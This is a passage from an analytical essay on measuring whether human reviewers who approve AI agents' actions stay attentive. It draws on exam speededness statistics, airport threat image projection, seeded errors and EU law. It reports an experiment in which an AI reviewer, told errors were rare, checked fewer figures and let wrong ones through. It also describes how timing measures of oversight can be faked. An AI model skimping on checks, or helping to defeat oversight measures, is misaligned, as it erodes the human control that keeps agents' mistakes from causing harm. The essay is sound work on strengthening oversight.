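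### How a busy log can hide a missed mistake

Participants rarely missed a defect through inactivity. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, they did something beyond the required check, such as running the code or asking the agent a question. The next table shows how far they got in each round of three tasks. They saw their first-round results before starting the second round.

| Step reached | First round | Second round |
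|---|---|---|
| Made some extra check | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

The share of defects that participants fixed nearly doubled between the rounds, but a log of only whether they made extra checks would have shown no change. Participants had become better at choosing checks and understanding the results.

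In the refund task, the agent's function was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its code might not reveal this. A sensible test with a cancelled charge would also miss the defect, because the function handled cancellations correctly. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. A log that only counts test runs records the test that reveals the defect in the same way as the tests that miss it.

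In 23 of the 71 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its work. In another five, they produced output that showed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. A log of actions couldn't reveal this failure unless it also recorded what the reviewer concluded.

These results suggest that the evidence-seeking signature proposed by Mitchell and colleagues could overstate scrutiny. A reviewer can open every file, scroll to the end and ask the agent whether it is sure, all without looking for any particular mistake, and a count of those events would still credit the reviewer. Classifying what each check could have revealed would be better, but that takes judgement. When two of the researchers independently coded a sample of participants' messages, they agreed on 75% of them.

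### Detecting a change in people who take tests

Exam researchers have used CUSUMs on individual test-takers since at least 1998, partly to detect speededness, which is when someone runs short of time and starts rushing or guessing. A reviewer who stops reading the edits partway through the day is much like a test-taker who stops reading the questions partway through an exam.

Shao, Li and Cheng used a different method in 2016, which Cheng and Shao (2021) describe and extend in *Application of Change Point Analysis of Response Time Data*. For every point in the test, the method compares two explanations of a person's right and wrong answers, one in which ability stays constant throughout and one in which it changes at that point. The estimated change point is where the second explanation improves the fit most. To check whether chance could produce such an improvement, the researchers shuffled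 the person's answers many times and repeated the calculation. A table in Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2022), *Exploration of change point analysis in detecting speededness*, appears to show that the original simulations used 500 test-takers and tests of 50 and 80 questions.

Cheng and Shao applied the idea to response times, using the same lognormal model as van der Linden. For R7's standardised residuals, their statistic simplifies to

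$$\Lambda = \max_m \frac{m(n-m)}{n}\left(\bar z_{\text{before}} - \bar z_{\text{after}}\right)^2$$

where *n* is the number of reviews in the log, *m* is the number before the possible change, and the two averages are the mean residuals before and after it. For R7's ten reviews, this gives the same split as PELT, after the third review. Like PELT, it works on a finished log, so it suits a monthly check better than a live alarm.

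In simulations, Cheng and Shao found that the method had high power, meaning it detected most of the speeded test-takers, and kept false positives under control. How accurately it dated the change depended heavily on where in the test the change came. One reason is that, under the formula, a change near the end produces a smaller statistic. If R7's times fall by one standard deviation halfway through a log of 200 reviews, the statistic will be around 50, compared with around 9.5 if they fall only for the last ten reviews.

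*Detecting Test Speededness Using Responses and/or Response Times* (2026) compares versions of change-point analysis that use answers, response times or both. In its simulations, response times alone worked much better than answers alone, and the combination worked best. This agrees with the calculations for R7, in which a review time carried about 20 times as much evidence as a decision to approve or override.

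The choice between a CUSUM and a change-point test depends on whether people change abruptly or gradually. *A Comprehensive Review and Comparison of CUSUM and Change-Point-Analysis Methods* (Yu and Cheng, 2020) compared 12 CUSUM statistics with three change-point statistics on simulated answers to tests of 40, 60 and 80 questions. The simulated test-takers either answered normally up to some question and then guessed at random, or gradually became less likely to answer correctly. Some CUSUMs did much better than the change-point tests when the change was abrupt, but the change-point tests improved greatly when it was gradual. Two CUSUMs did well under both conditions on the 80-question tests, but no statistic was always among the best three on the shorter ones.

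A reviewer who decides one day to stop reading resembles the first kind of test-taker, and one who slowly gets bored resembles the second. A team that doesn't know which pattern to expect could run a CUSUM after every review and a change-point test once a month.

Yu and Cheng also developed a change-point test for surveys, where tired or bored people sometimes fill in the last part at random. According to *Robust estimation of the latent trait in graded response models*, finding the change point lets researchers discard only the answers after it instead of the whole questionnaire. A team could likewise discard only the approvals R7 gave after a change point.

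Several features of this work also apply to reviewers. It follows one person through a sequence of items, accounts for how long each item normally takes, and has a workable model of response times. The main difference, as with rapid guessing, is that R7's edits are all different, so their difficulty is harder to estimate.

The larger limitation is that the researchers simulated the changes. High power shows that a method detects the kind of change they simulated, but not that real people become less careful when they speed up. Exam researchers can investigate this by scoring the answers after the estimated change point. A review log has no scores, but seeded errors can supply some.

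### Seeded errors at the airport

Airports have tested their security staff with seeded errors for decades. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the method's basic principles further back, to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of people who monitored radar or inspected industrial products.

The airport version is threat image projection. As a bag goes through the scanner, the software occasionally adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture. The screener presses a button on seeing a threat, and a message then shows whether it was projected. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. A message also appears if the screener misses a projected threat. The hit rate is the share of projected threats that the screener catches, so it estimates the detection probability directly.

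Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, asked whether hit rates can distinguish one screener from another. They compared each screener's hit rate on even days of the month with that on odd days. If the scores measure a real difference between people, the two rates should agree.

For 333 cabin-bag screeners, who saw about one projected threat in every 50 bags, the correlation was weak, at 0.19 over one month and 0.33 over seven. Nearly all of them caught nearly all the threats, so most of the remaining differences between them were due to chance. For 74 hold-baggage screeners, who had a harder set of images, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. Difficulty may not fully explain the gap, because the hold system showed complete images of prepared bags, while the cabin system inserted threats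 at random positions in images of passengers' own bags.

### How many seeded errors a team needs

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied the question on a much larger scale, with about 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 cabin-bag screeners over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. It increases with the number of threats according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

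$$r_2 = \frac{c\,r_1}{1+(c-1)r_1}$$

where r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ that of a test *c* times as long. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first indication and at least 0.8, ideally above 0.9, for decisions that affect someone's job.

| Reliability wanted | Threats needed per person, first half-year | Threats needed per person, last half-year |
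|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The numbers doubled because hit rates rose towards 90% and the screeners became harder to tell apart. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. By the end, no screener saw enough threats in half a year to reach a reliability of 0.9.

About 100 seeded errors per person is a reasonable first target for reviewers of AI agents. If 2% of the actions in R7's queue are seeded, R7 sees four seeded errors a month and needs 25 months to reach 100. Someone who reviews 50 actions a day needs five months at the same rate. A team of 20 such reviewers sees 100 in a week, so seeded errors can give an estimate for the team much sooner than for each member.

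Reliability depends on how much reviewers differ from each other, so the margin of error is more useful to a team that only wants to follow one reviewer. If R7's true detection probability is 50%, the 95% margin is about 10 percentage points with 100 seeded errors and 22 points with 20. A drop from 50% to 10% would show up clearly with 20 seeded errors before and 20 after, since R7 would catch about ten of the first set and two of the second. Reliably detecting a drop from 50% to 40% would take nearly 400 seeded errors in each period.

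Pooling also lets a team see when attention fades. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes an airport study in which screeners' detection of projected threats fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. Anthropic's experiment with one dangerous command per tester worked on the same principle.

### Why obvious errors overstate detection

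A seeded error is useful only if catching it takes about as much care as catching a real one. Suppose R7 catches 99% of obvious mistakes and 55% of subtle ones when reading carefully, but 95% and 15% when skimming. If R7 starts skimming, the expected number of misses among 100 obvious seeded errors rises from one to five, which could easily be chance. Among only 20 subtle ones, the expected number of catches falls from 11 to three. Using only obvious errors would also make R7 look as if they catch nearly everything, even while they skim and miss 85% of subtle mistakes.

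Similarly, Buser and colleagues cite a study in which airport screeners thought about a third of the projected cabin images looked unrealistic. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' hit rates on projected threats with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through screening. The odds of catching a real item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in hit rate. Screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected ones. The projected threats were useful for comparing screeners, but too easy for estimating how many real threats get through.

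To reveal this problem in software, Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the builder's own flaws that a checker misses by the share of independently seeded flaws that the checker misses. If R7 misses 60% of the agent's real mistakes and 30% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 2, and R7's results on seeded errors greatly overstate how well R7 catches real ones. Finding enough of the agent's real mistakes is difficult. Teams can reuse mistakes that somebody has already caught, but those are probably easier to catch than the ones nobody has noticed.

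A hit rate also depends on how readily someone raises an alarm. Hofer and Schwaninger found that some cabin screeners never signalled a threat when the software had not projected one, while others did so up to 19% of the time. They would therefore prefer a measure called d′, which uses both kinds of response:

$$d' = z(\text{detection probability}) - z(\text{needless override rate})$$

Here *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In the earlier example where R7 sensibly demanded stronger evidence from a better agent, R7's detection probability fell from 50% to 20%, but needless overrides also fell, from 2.3% to 0.2%. As a result, d′ stayed at about 2, so R7 could still tell good actions from bad ones as well as before, even though the change would have looked like a serious lapse from seeded errors alone. If R7 had instead stopped reading, and the detection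 probability had fallen to 10% with needless overrides still at 2.3%, d′ would have dropped to 0.7.

### Calibrating the time chart with a few seeded errors

Seeded errors are too rare to replace the time chart, but a few can help show what its alarms mean. Suppose R7 catches half the seeded errors when reviewing carefully and a tenth after a lapse. Each missed error adds ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, to the evidence for a lapse, and each caught one subtracts 1.61. An ordinary approval adds only 0.041 on the override chart, so one missed seeded error counts as much as 14 approvals. But if only 2% of actions are seeded, seeded errors add an average of 0.007 per review after a lapse, while the time chart gains 0.5 per review after a 40% fall in review time.

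The time chart is therefore the better alarm, and the team can save most of the seeded errors for when it goes off. If R7 then misses five in a row, that result is 19 times more likely after a lapse than under careful review. If the team had thought it equally likely that R7 had lapsed or become more skilled, the chance of a lapse is now 95%. With ten seeded errors, the team could simply treat two or fewer catches as a lapse. It would then wrongly flag a careful reviewer 5.5% of the time and miss a lapsed one 7% of the time.

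These calculations assume that one seeded error doesn't affect how a reviewer handles the next. Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that it might. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task just before had a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. A reviewer who learns about each seeded error immediately may briefly pay more attention and do better on the next one than on ordinary work.

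A team can also use its everyday seeded errors to test whether the time chart tracks detection at all. For each seeded error, the analyst records whether the reviewer caught it and how fast that person had been working just before. A suitable measure of speed is the EWMA of the residuals, *Z*, which is negative when someone is working faster than normal. The analyst then fits

$$\ln\frac{d}{1-d} = \alpha_i + \gamma Z$$

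where *d* is the detection probability, α sets the normal level for reviewer *i*, and γ measures how much detection changes with speed. Because each reviewer has a separate α, a naturally fast expert doesn't distort the result. And because *Z* covers only the reviews before the seeded error, the time someone spends dealing with that error can't produce the link, as it could in the coding experiment. The team should place the errors at random, so that hard ones don't happen to coincide with busy afternoons.

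If γ is close to zero, reviewers catch as many errors when they speed up, and the time chart is probably measuring skill or easier work. Suppose instead that γ is 1 and that R7 normally catches half of the seeded errors. R7's average of −1.09 at the alarm in the earlier example then corresponds to a detection probability of about 25%. The team could choose the chart's settings based on how much detection it is willing to lose. To detect a fall in R7's detection probability from 50% to 40%, it would look for a decrease of 0.4 standard deviations, or about 18% less time per review, and set the allowance to 0.2.

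The team of 20 would see about 400 seeded errors in a month. If reviewers' speeds vary only by chance, that is enough to estimate γ with a standard error of about 0.3, which is precise enough to detect a γ of 1. Real lapses would make speeds vary more, which would make the estimate more precise. R7 alone would see too few errors for this, so a small team would have to combine many months of data or use an estimate from reviewers doing similar work.

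A tired reviewer might both hurry and overlook errors, so even a clear link between speed and detection wouldn't show that one causes the other. An experiment could test this by changing how much reviewers check. Lijo ran one with an AI reviewer that compared figures in short briefs against company filings. When told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true error rate. The same design would work with people at an approval gate, using the review log to measure their times and seeded errors to measure what they missed.

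## Acting on an alarm without spoiling the measure

When the time chart raises an alarm, the team knows that R7 has probably sped up and roughly when, but not why. Several possible reasons have nothing to do with R7's attention, so the alarm justifies an investigation but not yet a conversation about R7's performance.

The team should check the possible reasons in the same order every time. The order below starts with changes that affect everyone, because they are easy to see in colleagues' charts. Disengagement comes last because it takes the most work to establish. A fixed order also makes it harder for a manager who already suspects R7 to skip straight to disengagement.

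| Possible reason | Where to look | What the team finds |
|---|---|---|
| Interface change | Release notes and colleagues' review times | No release, and colleagues' times are normal |
| Agent update | Agent version in the log | Same version for six weeks |
| Easier actions | A colleague compares edits from before and after | Similar difficulty |
| Workload | Actions per day | 40 a day instead of ten |
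| Disengagement | Second review of approvals, seeded errors | Still to be established |

### One alarm from start to finish

The findings in the table are invented and continue the ten-review example used to introduce the CUSUM. R7 did the first three reviews on Monday afternoon. On Tuesday a colleague went on leave, R7's queue grew to 40 actions a day, and the alarm came at the seventh review of the morning. When the team lead looked into it on Thursday evening, R7 had reviewed 120 actions since the estimated date of the change and approved 118.

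R7's typical time on a 40-line edit has halved to 34 seconds. But R7 now spends about 23 minutes a day on reviews, up from 11, and the new queue would take 45 minutes at the old pace. The complexity slope is still close to 0.6, so R7 seems to be hurrying through every edit rather than approving some by reflex. The heavier workload explains the speed, but we can't tell from it whether more mistakes got through.

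A second reviewer therefore re-examines a sample of the approvals. The sample should start at the estimated date of the change, or about 20 reviews earlier, because the estimate is often late when the decline was gradual. Suppose eight of the 118 approvals were for irreversible actions. The second reviewer checks all eight, since any damage from them is most urgent to contain, and then a random 50 of the other 110. The lead mixes in 50 approvals from well before the change and hides the dates, so the second reviewer can't tell which approvals are under suspicion.

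The eight irreversible actions are fine. Four of the 50 recent approvals are wrong, and so are two of the 50 older ones. At a rate of four in 50, the 60 recent approvals that nobody has re-examined would contain about five more mistakes, so the team checks those too.

Four mistakes against two is very weak evidence about R7. Even if the lapse were as bad as the one in the earlier example, which raised the share of wrong approvals from about 5% to 9%, detecting it reliably this way would take about 700 approvals from each period.

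The ten seeded errors the team kept in reserve are more informative. R7 catches two of them, which counts as a lapse by the rule given earlier. The lead moves the extra actions to another reviewer. R7's times return to normal within days, and R7 catches five of the next ten seeded errors. This recovery makes workload the likely cause. If R7 had stayed just as fast with ten actions a day, habituation would have been more likely.

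During the investigation, the team can require a second approval for irreversible actions. Reid and colleagues add that reviewers need the power to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back staged actions, because otherwise they can approve actions but not intervene.

Afterwards the team sets R7's sum back to zero but keeps the old baseline, since the hurried pace would count as normal under a new one. It should also keep the suspect approvals out of any data used to train the agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed plans, and training on those approvals leads the agent to produce more such plans. They present this as a risk, not a measured effect.

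### Breaks, rotation, fewer requests or more reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that spread long jobs over several people, but they give no figures for how well any of these works. A team can use the log to choose among them. If R7's reviews get faster through each day and recover overnight, R7 is probably tired, and breaks may help. If R7's reviews are fast from the start of the morning, breaks are unlikely to change much, but a few weeks of different work might.

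Rotation has drawbacks. In the Chromium OS study, reviewers were more likely to catch a security defect in a file they had reviewed often, so R7's replacement on the billing module may be fresher but know the code less well. Reviewers who move to unfamiliar work also need new baselines.

Sending reviewers fewer requests has the strongest indirect evidence. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they got more per patient, and Anthropic's testers rarely refused the dangerous command after 50 prompts. Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and level of risk. Above that limit, the system would have to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, but reviewers should still make some decisions themselves to stay in practice.

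Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect of sending fewer requests. The simulation uses 125 deliberately difficult actions by a coding agent, 83 of which Turan judged to need approval or blocking. These count as dangerous. A software guard gives each action a risk score, allows those below a threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action at review number ℓ is

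$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\; \ell - C)\bigr)$$

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review. From the 65th on, the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
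|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let through 57% of dangerous actions, while sending 64% of actions let through 42%. The extra requests tired the reviewer before some of the dangerous actions arrived.

Turan assumed this fatigue curve without fitting it to any real reviewer, says the result follows directly from that assumption, and calls for a study with people. The simulation shows only that more oversight can make a system less safe if reviewers tire in this way.

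The result also depends on the order of the queue. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, sending the rest afterwards could only help, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches a fifth of what would otherwise get through. In practice, sorting the queue would make some agents wait longer for an answer.

We can use the same curve to compare other remedies. If dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, one reviewer with a capacity of 25 who sees all 125 actions misses about 52% of the dangerous ones. Two reviewers who split the queue miss about 23%, as does one reviewer who takes a break halfway, provided the break restores them completely. Five reviewers miss none. These figures overstate the benefit of breaks and extra staff, because a fresh reviewer in the model never makes a mistake, whereas R7 misses half of the agent's mistakes on a good day.

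### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. R7's review time is informative because R7 normally has little reason to keep an action open except to read it. If a manager starts judging reviewers on review time, R7 has a reason to keep actions open without reading them, and a long review time no longer suggests that R7 reviewed the action carefully.

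| Measure | How to satisfy it without reading | What might reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Wait before clicking | Times that don't rise with complexity |
| Override rate | Reject harmless actions | A colleague finds that most overrides were needless |
| Complexity slope | Wait longer on longer edits | Little in the timing data |
| Files opened and questions asked | Open every file and ask the agent if it is sure | A judgement of what each check could have found |
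| Seeded errors | Learn to recognise them, or reject anything odd | New types of seeded error, or many needless overrides |
| Explaining a past decision | Repeat the agent's summary | Questions about details missing from the summary |

Rejecting actions at random takes R7 almost no effort, but it wastes the team's time. If the agent errs 10% of the time, about nine in ten of the rejected actions were sound, and the agent has to redo them needlessly.

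Timing measures are the easiest to defeat, so they work best when reviewers have no reason to try. A short script could hold each action open for the time R7's baseline predicts, plus some random variation, and neither the time chart nor the slope chart would show anything unusual.

A good score on seeded errors is harder to fake because R7 has to tell wrong actions from right ones. Seeded errors can still distort how people review, though. If most of them are wrong file paths, a reviewer who notices may check the paths and little else. The reviewer's score on seeded errors then rises while the probability of catching real mistakes falls.

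Reid and colleagues suggest another test, in which reviewers are asked to reconstruct what happened in some finished work, what evidence they used and where they could have intervened. Someone who never read an edit will struggle to explain it, but so may a careful reviewer who has read 200 others since. The test also takes far more time than reading a log.

Managers can game the measures too. A manager judged on the number of alarms could raise the threshold, or refit the baseline to recent reviews so that a decline no longer shows. A dated record of every change to the settings makes this easier to spot.

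### The case against monitoring reviewers

Measuring active review time requires recording scrolling, clicks and key presses, and that record also shows every time R7 leaves the desk. Mitchell and colleagues call such monitoring surveillance and warn that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate performance. Such reuse is tempting because the charts already show a figure for each person.

Monitoring also pressures fast experts to slow down. If the expert who reads twice as fast as R7 matched everyone else's pace, reviewing 50 edits of 100 lines would take about 49 minutes longer each day and catch no more mistakes. A personal baseline reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it, since experts who keep getting faster can still set off alarms.

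Another objection is that monitoring blames the wrong person. R7 lapsed because nobody arranged cover for a colleague's leave. An employer may find it easier to question R7 than to fix the schedule or redesign hundreds of nearly identical prompts.

Running a chart for each reviewer and telling managers only how many charts raised an alarm is better than reporting a simple team average, which would hide the problem. If one of 20 equally busy reviewers speeds up by one standard deviation, the team's average residual falls by only 0.05 standard deviations. In a team of three, though, managers may be able to identify someone even from the number of alarms.

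The software could also notify the reviewer first. R7 could have explained within minutes that the colleague was on leave, and a reviewer who knows they are tired can ask for help. A second review of irreversible actions shouldn't wait for the reviewer's reply. It can begin without naming R7 if the second reviewer gets a mix of everyone's approvals.

The employer can also keep the data out of decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal. Deleting the raw scroll and key-press records after a month, once an analyst has checked the idle cut-off, protects reviewers better than a promise about how the records will be used. These limits also give reviewers less reason to fake the measures. But they can't rule out every consequence. If R7 kept missing seeded errors after a rest and with a lighter queue, the team would have to stop relying on R7 to approve deletions, though it could do that without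 cutting R7's pay.

Monitoring reviewers is most justified when their approval is the last check before an irreversible action. For edits that a team can easily undo, dropping some approval requests is less intrusive than monitoring the person who answers them.

### What the law asks

The EU's AI Act and data protection law don't set a minimum review time, an expected override rate or a required detection probability. The AI Act's oversight duties cover only high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education and credit assessment. The duties probably apply to an agent that ranks job applicants but not to one that edits a billing module.

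These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, available on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. But a reviewer can be fully aware of this bias and still rubber-stamp. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard this awareness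 duty is to enforce, and argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does too little about how design and context cause the bias.

Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before an organisation acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. It doesn't specify how long each verification should take.

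*Article 26*, also on the European Commission's website, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A team that deletes its logs at six months should save R7's fitted baseline separately so that it can still measure a slow decline against it.

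*Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events that help people identify risks and monitor operation. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified the results. The article doesn't expressly require any system to record how long a reviewer actively examined an action, which is different from the time between the start and end of a use.

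Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they significantly affect someone. Regulators do not accept a token human review as a way around this restriction, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026). The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. Approving an agent's loan refusals in five seconds each may therefore not count as meaningful human involvement. A review log could be evidence in a dispute over this, but Article 22 sets no minimum review time.

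The AI Act also affects the monitoring itself, because it lists AI systems that evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a law firm that scores associates partly on turnaround times and uses the scores to allocate work. Its example of an exempt tool is one that looks for bias in anonymised past hiring decisions without influencing them. A recital to the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a lower-risk tool that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. R7's chart does something similar. But the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, and a chart with R7's name on it might do that.

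A CUSUM may not count as AI under the Act, because it follows a fixed formula and the Act's definition covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. A language model that rated each reviewer's diligence would fit the definition much better, and if it were high-risk, the employer would have to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it. Data protection law applies to any log that identifies R7, whichever method the employer uses.
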